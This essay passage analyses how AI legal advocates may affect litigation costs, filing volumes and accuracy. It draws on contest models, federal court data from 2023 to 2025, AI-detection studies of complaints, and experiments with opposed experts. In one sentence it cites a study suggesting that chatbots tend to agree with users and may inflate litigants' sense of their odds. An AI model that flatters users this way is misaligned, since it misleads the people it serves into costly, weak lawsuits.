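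Suppose two parties are fighting over stakes worth V, and each can buy effort at a price of c per hour. If they buy h₁ and h₂ hours, side 1 can expect to end up with

V × h₁/(h₁ + h₂) − c × h₁.

Side 1 keeps buying until the next hour adds only as much to its expected winnings as it costs. This happens when

V × h₂/(h₁ + h₂)² = c.

Side 2 does the same. Since both sides face the same price, c, they buy the same number of hours, h, and the condition becomes V/(4h) = c. Each side therefore buys V/(4c) hours and spends V/4, whatever the price.

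With $100,000 at stake and lawyers charging $200 an hour, each side buys 125 hours and spends $25,000. One more hour would then raise a side's chance of winning by about 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $200. If the price falls to $2 an hour, that extra hour is still worth $200, so both sides keep buying hours until they reach 12,500 each, when another hour is worth only $2. Each side still spends $25,000 and still has a 50% chance of winning.

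If the prices differ, side 1 wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂), where c₁ is its own price and c₂ is its opponent's. The table shows the results for the same $100,000.

| Price per hour | Hours bought | Each side spends | Side 1's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for both | 125 each | $25,000 | 50% |
| $2 for both | 12,500 each | $25,000 | 50% |
| $200 for side 1, $50 for side 2 | 80 and 320 | $16,000 | 20% |
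| $50 for both | 500 each | $25,000 | 50% |
| $2 for both, with a limit of 125 hours | 125 each | $250 | 50% |

When side 1 pays $200 an hour and side 2 pays $50, side 1 has only a 20% chance of winning. If an AI advocate cuts side 1's price to $50, the contest is even again, but each side now spends $25,000 instead of $16,000, and the adjudicator has 1,000 hours of work to review instead of 400. Making the contest fairer makes it more expensive because the weaker side doesn't try very hard in a one-sided contest.

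Katz (1988) reached similar results with a more general model in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*. A party with higher costs is less likely to win, which Katz regards as formal support for Galanter's argument about repeat players. Parties put the most effort into close cases. Katz also found that extra effort by the likely loser makes the likely winner work harder, while extra effort by the likely winner makes the likely loser give up sooner. If only the weaker side uses an AI advocate, the work on both sides could therefore increase.

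A limit on hours can reduce what both parties spend. If neither side may use more than 125 hours, each uses all of them at $2 an hour and spends $250. The chance of winning is the same as with two expensive lawyers, and each party saves $24,750. The limit only has an effect if it is lower than the number of hours the parties would otherwise choose. Courts can't easily count the hours an AI system works, but they can limit the number of pages each side files.

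### Does the extra effort help the better case?

The calculation above ignores the merits of the case, so all the spending looks wasteful. Economists including Farmer and Pecorino (1999), in *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game*, have added the merits to models of the contest. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, judged outcomes by their cost and by how well the plaintiff's success matched the defendant's true fault. They found that both the cost and the match depend on how strongly effort affects the outcome relative to true fault.

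*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews a standard version of the contest that raises each side's effort to a power r before comparing them. Each side then spends r × V/4, where V is the amount at stake, here $100,000. With r = 1, a side that works twice as hard as its opponent wins two times in three, and each side spends $25,000. With r = 0.2, working twice as hard gives only a 53% chance of winning, and each side spends $5,000. So an adjudicator who is hard to impress with extra work saves both parties money, as long as they know it, which they may not. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that complaints in US federal courts that looked AI-written cited more law but had no better win rate.

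*Choosing ADR or Litigation* (Deffains, Demougin and Desrieux, 2016) gives an argument for cheap advocacy. In its model, the side with the better case can make an equally effective argument for less money, presumably because it has more evidence. The paper varies how steeply costs rise as an argument gets stronger. The next table applies its formulas, without fixed costs, to a $100,000 dispute in which the better side's arguments cost a quarter as much as the other side's.

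| Cost of making an argument twice as effective | Each side spends | Chance that the better case wins |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times as much | $6,100 | 59% |
| 4 times as much | $11,100 | 67% |
| Twice as much | $16,000 | 80% |

If each improvement to an argument costs much more than the last, both sides stop early and luck decides more of the result. If the cost rises slowly, they spend more, but the better case wins more often. AI advocates probably slow the rise, since checking another thousand documents costs little more than checking the last thousand. The gain in accuracy may still not be worth the extra spending.

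This depends heavily on good cases being cheaper to argue than bad ones. If an AI advocate can argue that a new carpet was old as easily as it can argue that an old carpet was old, the better case's chance of winning falls to 50% and each side's spending rises to $25,000. The effect of AI advocates on accuracy may therefore depend less on how persuasive they are than on whether they help the party that is right more than its opponent.

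### A fixed price or endless effort?

The two models give very different predictions about cheap AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side loses its advocate's fee. If an AI advocate costs $20 and there is nothing more to buy, each party would save only $20 by agreeing not to use one, so the dilemma nearly disappears for them.

The remaining burden falls on whoever has to read and respond. If each side files 300 pages where it used to file 30, a judge who reads 40 pages an hour needs 15 hours to read both filings instead of an hour and a half. Neither party pays for those hours, so neither has much reason to write less. An opponent without an AI advocate also has to read the other side's 300 pages.

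In the contest model, a lower price doesn't help the parties, because they spend what they save on more effort. This result depends on the unrealistic assumption that the chance of winning depends only on each side's share of the total effort, so going from 12,500 hours to 25,000 helps a party just as much as going from five to ten. Katz treats this as a special case, in which every doubling of effort produces the same number of new arguments. His equations imply that a lower price reduces the parties' bills if arguments run out faster than that, even without a limit on hours, and raises them if arguments run out more slowly.

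In the dispute over a £700 deposit, the gains from extra work would run out quickly. There is one carpet, one inventory and perhaps 40 messages, and a tenth search through them is unlikely to find anything new. In the legal research benchmark described earlier, the models that ran for longer were no more accurate, which also suggests that returns can flatten. Ordinary users' patience is another limit. They still have to find the photographs and decide whether to accept an offer, and their time is as valuable as before. For small disputes like this, the model with a fixed price is probably more accurate.

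A commercial lawsuit may be different because the parties can have millions of documents, several expert witnesses and many possible motions and appeals, and each filing gives the other side something new to answer. In such a case, the contest model could be roughly right over a very wide range of effort.

Both models also leave out settlement. If two parties each expect to spend $25,000, they can save $50,000 between them by settling before they start, so many parties will never spend the money. But as Katz notes, many cases settle only after the parties have spent heavily preparing for trial.

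### The history of digital discovery

Curl and colleagues expect AI to follow the contest model, and their main evidence is discovery. In American discovery, the party that holds the documents has to search them on its opponent's behalf, usually at its own expense, although it would rather reveal as little as possible. The opponent can drive up that expense by asking for far too much, and the party searching can respond by handing over so many irrelevant documents that the useful ones are hard to find.

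Lawyers did this long before documents were digital. The law professor Charles Yablon described a team that printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that the other side's lawyers could barely read them and would feel sick when they tried.

A party can gain by raising its opponent's costs, even if this does nothing to strengthen its own case. In the deposit example, the landlord expected a hearing to cost £100 and was willing to pay up to £520 to avoid it. In an afternoon, the tenant's AI advocate could produce enough filings to raise that cost to £300. The landlord would then pay up to £720, which is more than the whole deposit deduction.

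Discovery remained expensive after documents went digital. When parties use it, discovery accounts for a third to a half of the cost of a lawsuit. In cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, the largest US companies spent an average of $66 million each on litigation in 2000 and $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues see a similar pattern in contracts. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016, though the law professor John Coates considers the extra length a valuable response to new legal risks.

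These figures can't show that computers raised the cost of discovery. The company figures cover all litigation costs, not only discovery, and general prices in the United States rose by about a quarter over the same years. The figures also come from very large cases, and nobody knows what those cases would have cost with the same number of emails and no search software. Law professor Alexandra Lahav thinks that discovery is less of a problem than lawyers claim and that its costs are justified in high-value cases, but her main point is that the evidence is too poor for anyone to be confident either way.

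### Why AI might turn out differently

The best objection to the analogy is that AI makes reading cheaper as well as writing. Burying an opponent in documents works because the opponent has to pay a person hundreds of dollars an hour to read them. If the opponent's AI advocate can find the 12 relevant pages among a million for a few dollars, the tactic no longer does much harm. Engstrom and the law professor Jonah Gelbach hoped that technology-assisted review, an older kind of software, might eventually fix discovery in a similar way. It learns from documents that lawyers have already labelled and then sorts the rest.

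Curl and colleagues reasonably reply that US federal rules require discovery to be proportionate to the needs of the case, so if each document costs less to review, judges may let the parties demand more documents. Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to object. In the contest model, courts would raise the limit on effort as effort became cheaper.

Another objection is that many disputes start with unequally matched sides. Curl and colleagues mainly consider what happens when both parties adopt the same kind of technology, and for two companies with good lawyers, plausibly little changes except the volume. A tenant who had no lawyer before is in a different position. In the contest model, lowering her price from $200 an hour to the landlord's $50 raises her chance of winning from 20% to 50%. If her landlord later upgrades to a better model, she might lose some of this gain, but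 she wouldn't necessarily return to 20%.

They acknowledge that their argument has limits. It doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as most estate planning. Some legal questions aren't complicated enough for the escalation to continue indefinitely, and page limits may stop it in others. Where it stops, they expect the judge's time to become the bottleneck.

Their claim that AI won't make disputes cheaper by default therefore seems most convincing for large lawsuits with many documents and few limits on what the parties may file. It is much weaker for small claims with few documents, where the parties will soon run out of things to say. Even there, an AI advocate can make the same argument at ten times the length, and the judge has to read all of it to find out that it is repetitive.

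## Has AI already increased litigation?

The contest model describes two parties already in a dispute, but cheap advocacy can also change how many disputes reach court. In the simplest economic account, people sue when their expected award (the chance of winning times the amount at stake) exceeds the cost of suing.

US federal courts charge $405 to file a case, about double the median fee in state courts, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). Suppose someone without a lawyer needs 60 hours to write the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and values their time at $25 an hour. If an AI advocate cuts the work to four hours, filing costs $505 instead of $1,905. The table applies these costs to four invented claims and ignores any work after filing.

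| Claim | Chance of winning | Amount | Expected award | Gain from suing without AI | Gain from suing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and large | 70% | $20,000 | $14,000 | $12,095 | $13,495 |
| Strong but small | 80% | $1,500 | $1,200 | −$705 | $695 |
| Weak but large | 4% | $30,000 | $1,200 | −$705 | $695 |
| Almost hopeless | 1% | $30,000 | $300 | −$1,605 | −$205 |

The small strong claim and the large weak claim have the same expected value, so the lower cost of litigation brings both into court. The higher cost was a poor test of merit because it had kept both out.

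Only the filing fee now deters the almost hopeless claim. Federal courts waive the fee for people who can't afford it, which leaves them with $100 of work for a claim with an expected value of $300. The fee also deters the claim only if the plaintiff estimates the odds correctly. If a chatbot convinces the plaintiff that the chance of winning is 5%, the claim will seem to be worth $1,500. *The New Pro Se* suggests that this may explain some weak filings, because language models tend to agree with their users.

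Some people also sue because they want to be heard. Others expect the defendant to settle to avoid the cost of a hearing, so a settlement doesn't prove that a claim had merit.

### More cases, and more in each case

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, early in federal fiscal year 2023, which began that October.

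| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2005 to 2022 | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Self-represented cases grew more than their share of all cases suggests. In 2023 the number of self-represented cases was already 18% above its average, but the share barely moved because people with lawyers also filed more. By 2025 the courts were receiving about 31,000 more civil cases a year than the average before AI, and self-represented litigants accounted for 59% of the increase.

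Almost all the new self-represented litigants are plaintiffs. Their cases rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167 in 2025. Some of these people might once have hired a lawyer and now use a chatbot instead. But the number of represented cases didn't fall, which suggests that most of the newcomers would not have sued before. (It isn't conclusive, because new clients could have replaced the ones who left.)

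Vermont provides the clearest example of how AI can bring people to court. Its federal court used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, and in 2024 it received 1,121. Nearly all the extra cases came from immigrants who had waited a long time for a decision on an application, such as one for a green card, and wanted a judge to order the agency to decide. Online groups shared instructions for filing without a lawyer. In one widely read post, an applicant with no legal knowledge described asking Microsoft Copilot for a draft and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. The applications and delays were real, so many of the claims may have been good. Applicants chose Vermont because its court was small and fast. Leaving it out lowers the national share of self-represented cases by less than half a percentage point.

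Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the items in a court's record of a case, such as motions, responses, orders and hearings. They matched 46 million entries to cases in 54 of the 94 federal districts. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. The number of cases per court must therefore have grown by roughly 87% (2.58 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 1.87), which accounts for more of the increase than the extra activity within each case.

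An entry can be a one-page notice or a 300-page brief, and some entries are the judge's own orders, so these counts only roughly measure how much a judge has to read. Cases haven't slowed down so far. About the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as in 2015 to 2019.

### How can anyone tell that AI wrote a complaint?

The rise in filings shows only that something changed after 2022. To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram put the probability that AI had generated the text above zero.

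The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The last figure is 36 of 200 complaints, so given sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy contained no legal text, and that some detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language. Pangram's results on the 800 early complaints address much of this. Those complaints were legal texts from before ChatGPT, many presumably full of stock phrases, and Pangram made at most one mistake on them. But these results can't rule out that people have since started to write more like chatbots without using one.

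Georgetown Law's other worry is that detectors miss AI text that someone has paraphrased or mixed with their own. If so, the true share is higher than 18%. The sample also contains too few self-represented litigants, because it comes from an archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents. (Georgetown Law describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented, but the sample includes lawyers' complaints too.)

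*The New Pro Se* used a more transparent method on 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers in two large categories, civil rights cases and "other statutory" cases. It scored each complaint on three features that are more common in AI text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the paper subtracted the share of high-scoring complaints before ChatGPT from the share afterward. By this measure, AI drafting raised the share by 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms.

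All three features can occur in careful human writing, but the share of freely written complaints with strong signs of all three rose from 2% to 8%. The share of high-scoring complaints also rose almost exactly in step with the number of ChatGPT users. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anything that grew steadily between 2023 and 2025 would show a similar correlation.

### Do AI-written complaints fail more often?

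*The New Pro Se* reports that judges dismissed 61.1% of the freely written complaints that looked AI-drafted and 53.6% of the others. The cases that looked AI-drafted also tended to end earlier, often before the defendant had answered. When a judge ruled for one side, the plaintiff won 6.4% of the cases that looked AI-drafted and 8.4% of the rest.

The win rates, three out of 47 and 28 out of 333, rest on too few wins for the difference to be statistically meaningful. The difference in dismissals is probably not due to chance, but it has several possible explanations other than AI making anyone's case worse.

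Part of the gap could arise because the study covers only finished cases, and recent cases have had less time to finish. Complaints that look AI-drafted are newer on average, because AI use kept rising. Suppose that in every 100 cases, judges dismiss 60 within six months and the other 40 settle after a year. Among finished cases, the dismissal rate will then be 60% for those filed two years ago and 100% for those filed eight months ago.

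AI may also have brought in people with weaker claims, as we would expect from how people decide whether to file. Of the complaints that looked AI-drafted, 79% came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others. Weaker claims can make the win rate misleading, because it can fall even when AI helps everyone. Suppose 100 people sue and 10 win. If AI raises their chance of winning from 10% to 12% and attracts another 100 people with a 4% chance, 16 of the 200 will win, and the win rate will fall to 8%.

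The groups also overlap. Some people whose complaints looked human-written had probably used AI for research or rewritten its draft, and some whose complaints looked AI-drafted had written every word themselves.

AI could still weaken a complaint. A federal complaint has to give enough specific facts to make the claim plausible, and a chatbot that hasn't been given those facts may cite case law instead. Complaints that looked AI-drafted cited about 37% more law per thousand words than other recent complaints. That fits this explanation, but the data can't separate the strength of a claim from how well the chatbot presented it.

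Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases from before and after AI became available, regardless of who wrote the filings. Because newer cases might still be open, they included only cases filed at least 180 days earlier and examined the outcomes of those that ended within 180 days of filing.

| Result within 180 days | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
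| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law says the fall in losses suggests that self-represented litigants may be doing better. But a dismissal is usually a defeat too, and losses and dismissals together fell only from 79% to 76%. These results are compatible with those of *The New Pro Se*. If 14% of complaints are AI-drafted and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

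Self-represented plaintiffs also did badly before AI. They lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said access to court seems to have increased, but that it is unclear whether people are getting more substantive justice.

Cases have doubled while outcome rates have stayed roughly constant, so more people obtain something. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Some of those settlements must have gone to people with good claims who would not have sued before. Defendants may have agreed to others to avoid legal bills. Court databases record how a case ended but not whether the plaintiff deserved to win, so researchers would have to read a sample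 of complaints and judge their merits, which *The New Pro Se* proposes as future work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, some litigants have won with AI's help, but no database tracks how many.

### AI or hard times?

Everyone with an internet connection got ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers can't compare courts that had it with courts that didn't. For this reason, Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". Georgetown Law argues that they neglected other causes, above all economic hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and often can't afford lawyers.

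But the number of self-represented defendants fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896 in 2025, when it should have risen if debt lawsuits were behind the surge. Hardship can also create plaintiffs, such as people who lose their jobs and sue for discrimination, but data on fee waivers suggest that this explains at most a small part of the surge. *The New Pro Se* reports that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% before ChatGPT to 36% after it. Because total filings rose, the number with a waiver still grew by about 31%, but the number who paid the fee grew by about 72%.

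Georgetown Law also points out that self-represented filings were already rising in 2021, but that rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic. In the case-level database that Shah and Levy use (which gives higher shares than the court totals in the table above), self-represented cases made up 14.1% of the total in 2019, 12.5% in 2021 and 14.1% again in 2022. The share rose above its 2019 level only after 2022, reaching 17.1% in 2024 and 19.9% in 2025. *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million filings since 2008, found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3 points a year afterwards. Controlling for the pandemic hardly changed the result.

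The financial crisis is a better precedent for Georgetown Law's argument. Georgetown calculates that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, from 10% of the federal docket to 14%. Shah and Levy describe the same years as stable, perhaps because the court totals differ from the case-level database. If the increase was real, a recession can produce a rise almost as large as the recent one. But US unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and stayed below 5% from 2022 to 2025, so hardship would have to explain a larger and faster rise in a much stronger labour market.

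The results by case type are harder to interpret. Shah and Levy divided 86 types into "simple" ones, in which many people represented themselves before AI, and "complex" ones, in which few did. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group, which includes civil rights and foreclosure cases, and barely moved in the complex group, which includes patents. Docket entries per self-represented case rose by 48% in the simple group and hardly at all in the complex one.

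Shah and Levy see this as a sign of AI, which helps most where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. Georgetown Law replies that patent holders and investors are much richer than people facing foreclosure. But the complex group also includes Social Security disability appeals, wage claims and car accidents, each more common than patent cases. If hardship were driving the surge, these cases should have surged too. In *The New Pro Se*, the self-represented share of Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points.

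Still, the split doesn't prove AI was responsible. Anything that made people a little more willing to represent themselves would probably have had the largest effect where self-representation was already common.

Federal politics may explain some of the jump in 2025. Georgetown Law notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions by that October, and that the Justice Department had frozen new civil rights litigation. People these agencies once protected may have had to sue for themselves, and civil rights cases did grow unusually fast. But the share had already risen by three points by the end of fiscal 2024, four months before the new administration took office.

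AI therefore seems the best single explanation for the surge, but the size of its effect is uncertain. In *The New Pro Se*, the extra filings since ChatGPT's release make up about 35% of all self-represented filings in that period. The study detected AI drafting in only about 10% of complaints, counting both court forms and freely written ones. Either its measure misses most AI use, including use by people who only asked a chatbot whether they had a case, or AI accounts for a minority of the extra lawsuits.

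### State courts and British tribunals

New evidence from California supports the view that earlier measures miss a lot of AI use. State courts handle over 90% of American litigation, and Stanford researchers have now looked for AI drafting in four of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that this was difficult because legal documents contain so much standard language that detectors have little original text to analyze. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings.

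To calibrate their method, the researchers needed documents that AI had certainly helped to write. They used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations, and compared them with filings from before ChatGPT. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled the first group more than the second. Lawyers who check their citations may also edit AI text more carefully, so this method could miss their use of AI.

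In Santa Clara, the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share in San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. Among complaints from self-represented litigants in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while about a third of lawyers' complaints showed signs of AI (Focal News, *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged*, 2026).

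These figures measure how people write complaints, not whether more people are suing. If people who would have sued anyway started using chatbots, AI drafting could reach 72% without any additional cases. Dan Ho, a law professor who worked on the study, thinks AI could improve complaints from people with little legal knowledge. He also worries about unreliable arguments that cite real cases.

AI will probably have its greatest effect where complaining is free, because a filing fee is a cost that AI can't reduce. In the example at the start of this section, AI reduced the cost of filing a federal case by 73%. Without the fee, it would have reduced the cost by 93%, from $1,500 to $100. British employment tribunals are free for claimants, as are ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public bodies and companies. An ombudsman also usually gathers the evidence, so a complainant may need to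 write only one good letter.

As this would lead us to expect, some British employment lawyers see a surge of long, detailed claims that are hard to sort through and may misuse the law, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Their accounts resemble the complaints from letting agents described earlier. They are impressions rather than counts, and lawyers may remember a 90-page claim more vividly than an ordinary one. A long claim can also contain a good case that its author didn't know how to shorten.

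Public bodies may struggle most as defendants, because they can't easily hire more people to reply. Shah and Levy warn that if AI makes it cheaper to sue a federal agency but not cheaper for the agency to respond, unanswered cases will pile up. They say civil rights, immigration and benefit appeals are at risk. The Vermont cases show how quickly this can happen, although the fall in the self-represented share of Social Security cases suggests it isn't happening everywhere.

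### Mostly one side so far

Nearly all the extra self-represented plaintiffs in federal court are suing someone who isn't self-represented. In 2025, both sides represented themselves in only about 3% of the cases with a self-represented plaintiff. So most of the measured growth probably comes from one side gaining an advocate against an opponent who already had one or could afford one. These cases resemble the eviction trials more than a contest between two AI advocates.

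In debt collection, AI may be helping the stronger side. Georgetown Law cites evidence from state courts that companies use AI to file debt claims in bulk, and says the companies hope to win many of them by default. If many debtors used AI advocates to answer these claims, the companies would have to prove more of them, and courts would have to review evidence in cases that now end without any.

The closest federal evidence on what happens when both sides gain AI comes from cases with no self-represented parties. Docket entries in the first 180 days of these cases rose from 18.2 to 22.5 per case (23%). Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too and warn of an arms race. The increase is consistent with both the cancellation hypothesis and lawyers finding more evidence that matters, and a count of docket entries is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

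## When do opposed advocates help a judge find the truth?

Court records can't show whether extra argument makes decisions more accurate, so economists have built models in which the parties know the truth, and worked out how much of it reaches the judge.

### Every fact helps someone

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) gives the most optimistic result. It assumes that a party can hide a fact but can't fake one. Suppose the carpet in the deposit dispute was eight years old when the tenant moved in, and the landlord has the invoice that proves it.

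If only the landlord gives evidence, a trusting judge who hears nothing about the carpet's age might assume it is four years old, so a landlord with an older carpet will keep quiet. A suspicious judge would reason that a landlord with a newer carpet would have produced the invoice, and so would assume the carpet is older, say six years. But then a landlord with a five-year-old carpet would produce the invoice, so the judge would assume that a silent landlord's carpet is older still. A judge who follows this reasoning to the end assumes the worst of any landlord who stays silent, so hiding the invoice gains the landlord nothing. This works only if the judge knows that the landlord has an invoice and stays suspicious through every step.

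Now suppose the tenant also has a copy of the invoice. The judge can go back to trusting everyone and start by guessing that the carpet is four years old. It is actually older, so the guess hurts the tenant, who produces the invoice. If the carpet had been one year old, the landlord would have produced it instead. Any wrong guess leaves one party worse off than the truth would, and that party can prove the truth, so the judge will reach the right answer without any expertise beyond being able to read an invoice.

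### Why hire two partisans?

The landlord and the tenant in that example already have the facts. In most disputes, somebody has to look for them, and it isn't obvious why that should be two partisans rather than one neutral investigator.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain this by how investigators are rewarded. It is hard to observe how thoroughly someone searched, so the reward may have to depend on the decision that follows. In a simplified example, one search might find evidence for the tenant and another might find evidence for the landlord. Each search costs $50 and succeeds half the time. The judge splits the disputed sum unless the evidence points only one way.

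Suppose a neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the judge doesn't split the sum. After one search, the chance of a bonus is 50%. After both, it is still 50%, because the judge splits the sum if both searches succeed and their evidence cancels out. The second search costs the investigator $50 without raising the chance of a bonus, and an investigator who found evidence on both sides would gain by hiding one side's. A bonus for splitting the sum would be even worse, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

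An advocate's discovery always helps the client, turning a loss into a split if the opponent has found something and a split into a win if not. As long as each of these improvements is worth more than $100 to the client, both advocates search and the judge hears about both sides.

This argument weakens as searching gets cheaper. For a few dollars, a court could have an AI system search a file for evidence on both sides, with no bonus needed to motivate it. The parties would still know better where to look. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh that advantage against a neutral investigator's lack of bias and find that neither system is always better.

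### What if each side reports only what helps it?

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that is prejudiced before the trial and naively treats the evidence as a random sample, although the parties have selected it. The model jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, provided that both sides choose to produce evidence.

Suppose 40% of the facts in a $100,000 dispute favour the plaintiff, and the right award is 40% of the money. Each side examines some facts at random and reports only those that favour it. The jury counts the reports and divides the money accordingly.

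| Facts the plaintiff examines | Facts the defendant examines | Plaintiff reports | Defendant reports | Award to the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 | $40,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 160 | 60 | about $73,000 |
| 100 | 400 | 40 | 240 | about $14,000 |
| 400 | 400 | 160 | 240 | $40,000 |

When both sides examine the same number of facts, their selections offset each other exactly, but when one side examines four times as many, the ratio of the reports is wrong by a factor of four. The award therefore stays correct if both sides have AI advocates that quadruple their search, but it can be badly wrong if only one side has one.

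The contest model helps to explain why the sides might search equally hard. If examining a fact costs each side $100 and 40% of facts favour the plaintiff, a favourable fact costs the plaintiff $250 on average and the defendant $167. The plaintiff's share of the reported facts is the defendant's cost per favourable fact divided by the sum of both sides' costs, 167/(250 + 167), or 40%. Each side examines 240 facts, and the plaintiff reports 96 while the defendant reports 144. If an AI advocate cuts only the plaintiff's cost of examining a fact to $25, the plaintiff examines four times as many facts as the defendant and its share rises to 73%.

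The parties' choices can offset a jury's prejudice in the same way. Suppose the jury starts out as if it had already heard 50 facts for the defendant. The defendant then gains less from each further fact and stops after reporting 94. With the 50 imaginary facts, that makes 144 again, and the plaintiff still gets 40%. But if the prejudice is worth more than 144 facts, the defendant reports nothing, and the plaintiff can't close the gap alone.

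More searching by both sides also reduces the role of luck. If each side examines only ten facts, chance alone typically moves the plaintiff's share about 11 percentage points away from the truth. If each examines 1,000, the typical error is about one point. In the contest model, however, cheaper searching doesn't reduce what the parties spend.

A small dispute may have only 50 relevant facts, 20 favoring the tenant and 30 favoring the landlord. If the tenant's AI advocate finds all 20 while the landlord's busy letting agent finds only ten of the 30, the tenant seems to have two-thirds of the evidence. If the agent also uses an AI advocate that reads the whole file and finds all 30, the tenant's share falls to its true value of 40%, and a better model on either side would find nothing more. Unequal AI advocates should therefore distort large disputes more than small ones, as long as the weaker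 advocate can at least read everything.

Real judges don't just count facts, and one decisive document can outweigh 50 minor ones. The example also assumes that every reported fact is true.

### An experiment with opposed experts

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested what happens when the experts can lie. They gave 324 students maths problems from a university entrance test, each with two possible answers and a 60-second limit. Students earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank.

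Before each problem, the researchers picked two students as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every student who got the problem right, and the other earned 50 cents for every student who got it wrong. Each then recommended an answer. The other students knew that the experts had opposite interests but not which expert was on their side. In some versions, experts paid a penalty for lying, or the researchers checked their statements and replaced any false ones. In another version, the experts could give reasons and answer each other's up to three times. The table compares each version with students who worked alone.

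| What accompanied the two recommendations | Change in the chance of a correct answer | Change in earnings per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +14 points | +6 cents |
| $15 penalty for lying | +56 points | +29 cents |
| $1 penalty for lying | +51 points | +23 cents |
| Checks on every statement | +54 points | +24 cents |
| A 50% chance of a check | +23 points | +1 cent |
| Reasons and replies, free of charge | +44 points | +13 cents |

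The 14-point gain from opposed recommendations alone fell just short of statistical significance. It came from cases where both experts told the truth. Students seem to have assumed that experts who agreed must be right, and such experts nearly always were.

The version with reasons is closest to a dispute between advocates. The expert who profited from mistakes lied every time, so the students always heard contradictory advice. They still did much better than students who worked alone, apparently because they could recognise the better reason.

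The figures for correct answers exaggerate the benefits because they count blanks as failures. A 56-point rise is possible only if students working alone got fewer than half of these two-option problems right, so many of them probably left blanks. Earnings are a fairer measure, and they suggest that reasons helped less than half as much as the $15 penalty.

A maths problem is also unusually easy to check once someone has explained it. In a second analysis, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that giving students reasons closed the gap between those who were good and bad at maths, but that both groups still did worse on hard problems than on easy ones. AI advocates can give any judge a clear explanation, but whether the judge can check it depends on the dispute.

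A more recent experiment, reported in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), had a less encouraging result. Two participants saw a number between −100 and 100, and a third had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One of the informed participants always wanted the guess to be positive, and the other always wanted it to be negative. Both could misreport the number, but bigger lies cost more. Hearing from both rather than only one did not make the guesses more accurate, and it roughly doubled the total spent on lying. The guesser saw only the two reported numbers and had no arguments to compare, which may be why opposition helped so little.

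### When only the wrong side has the evidence

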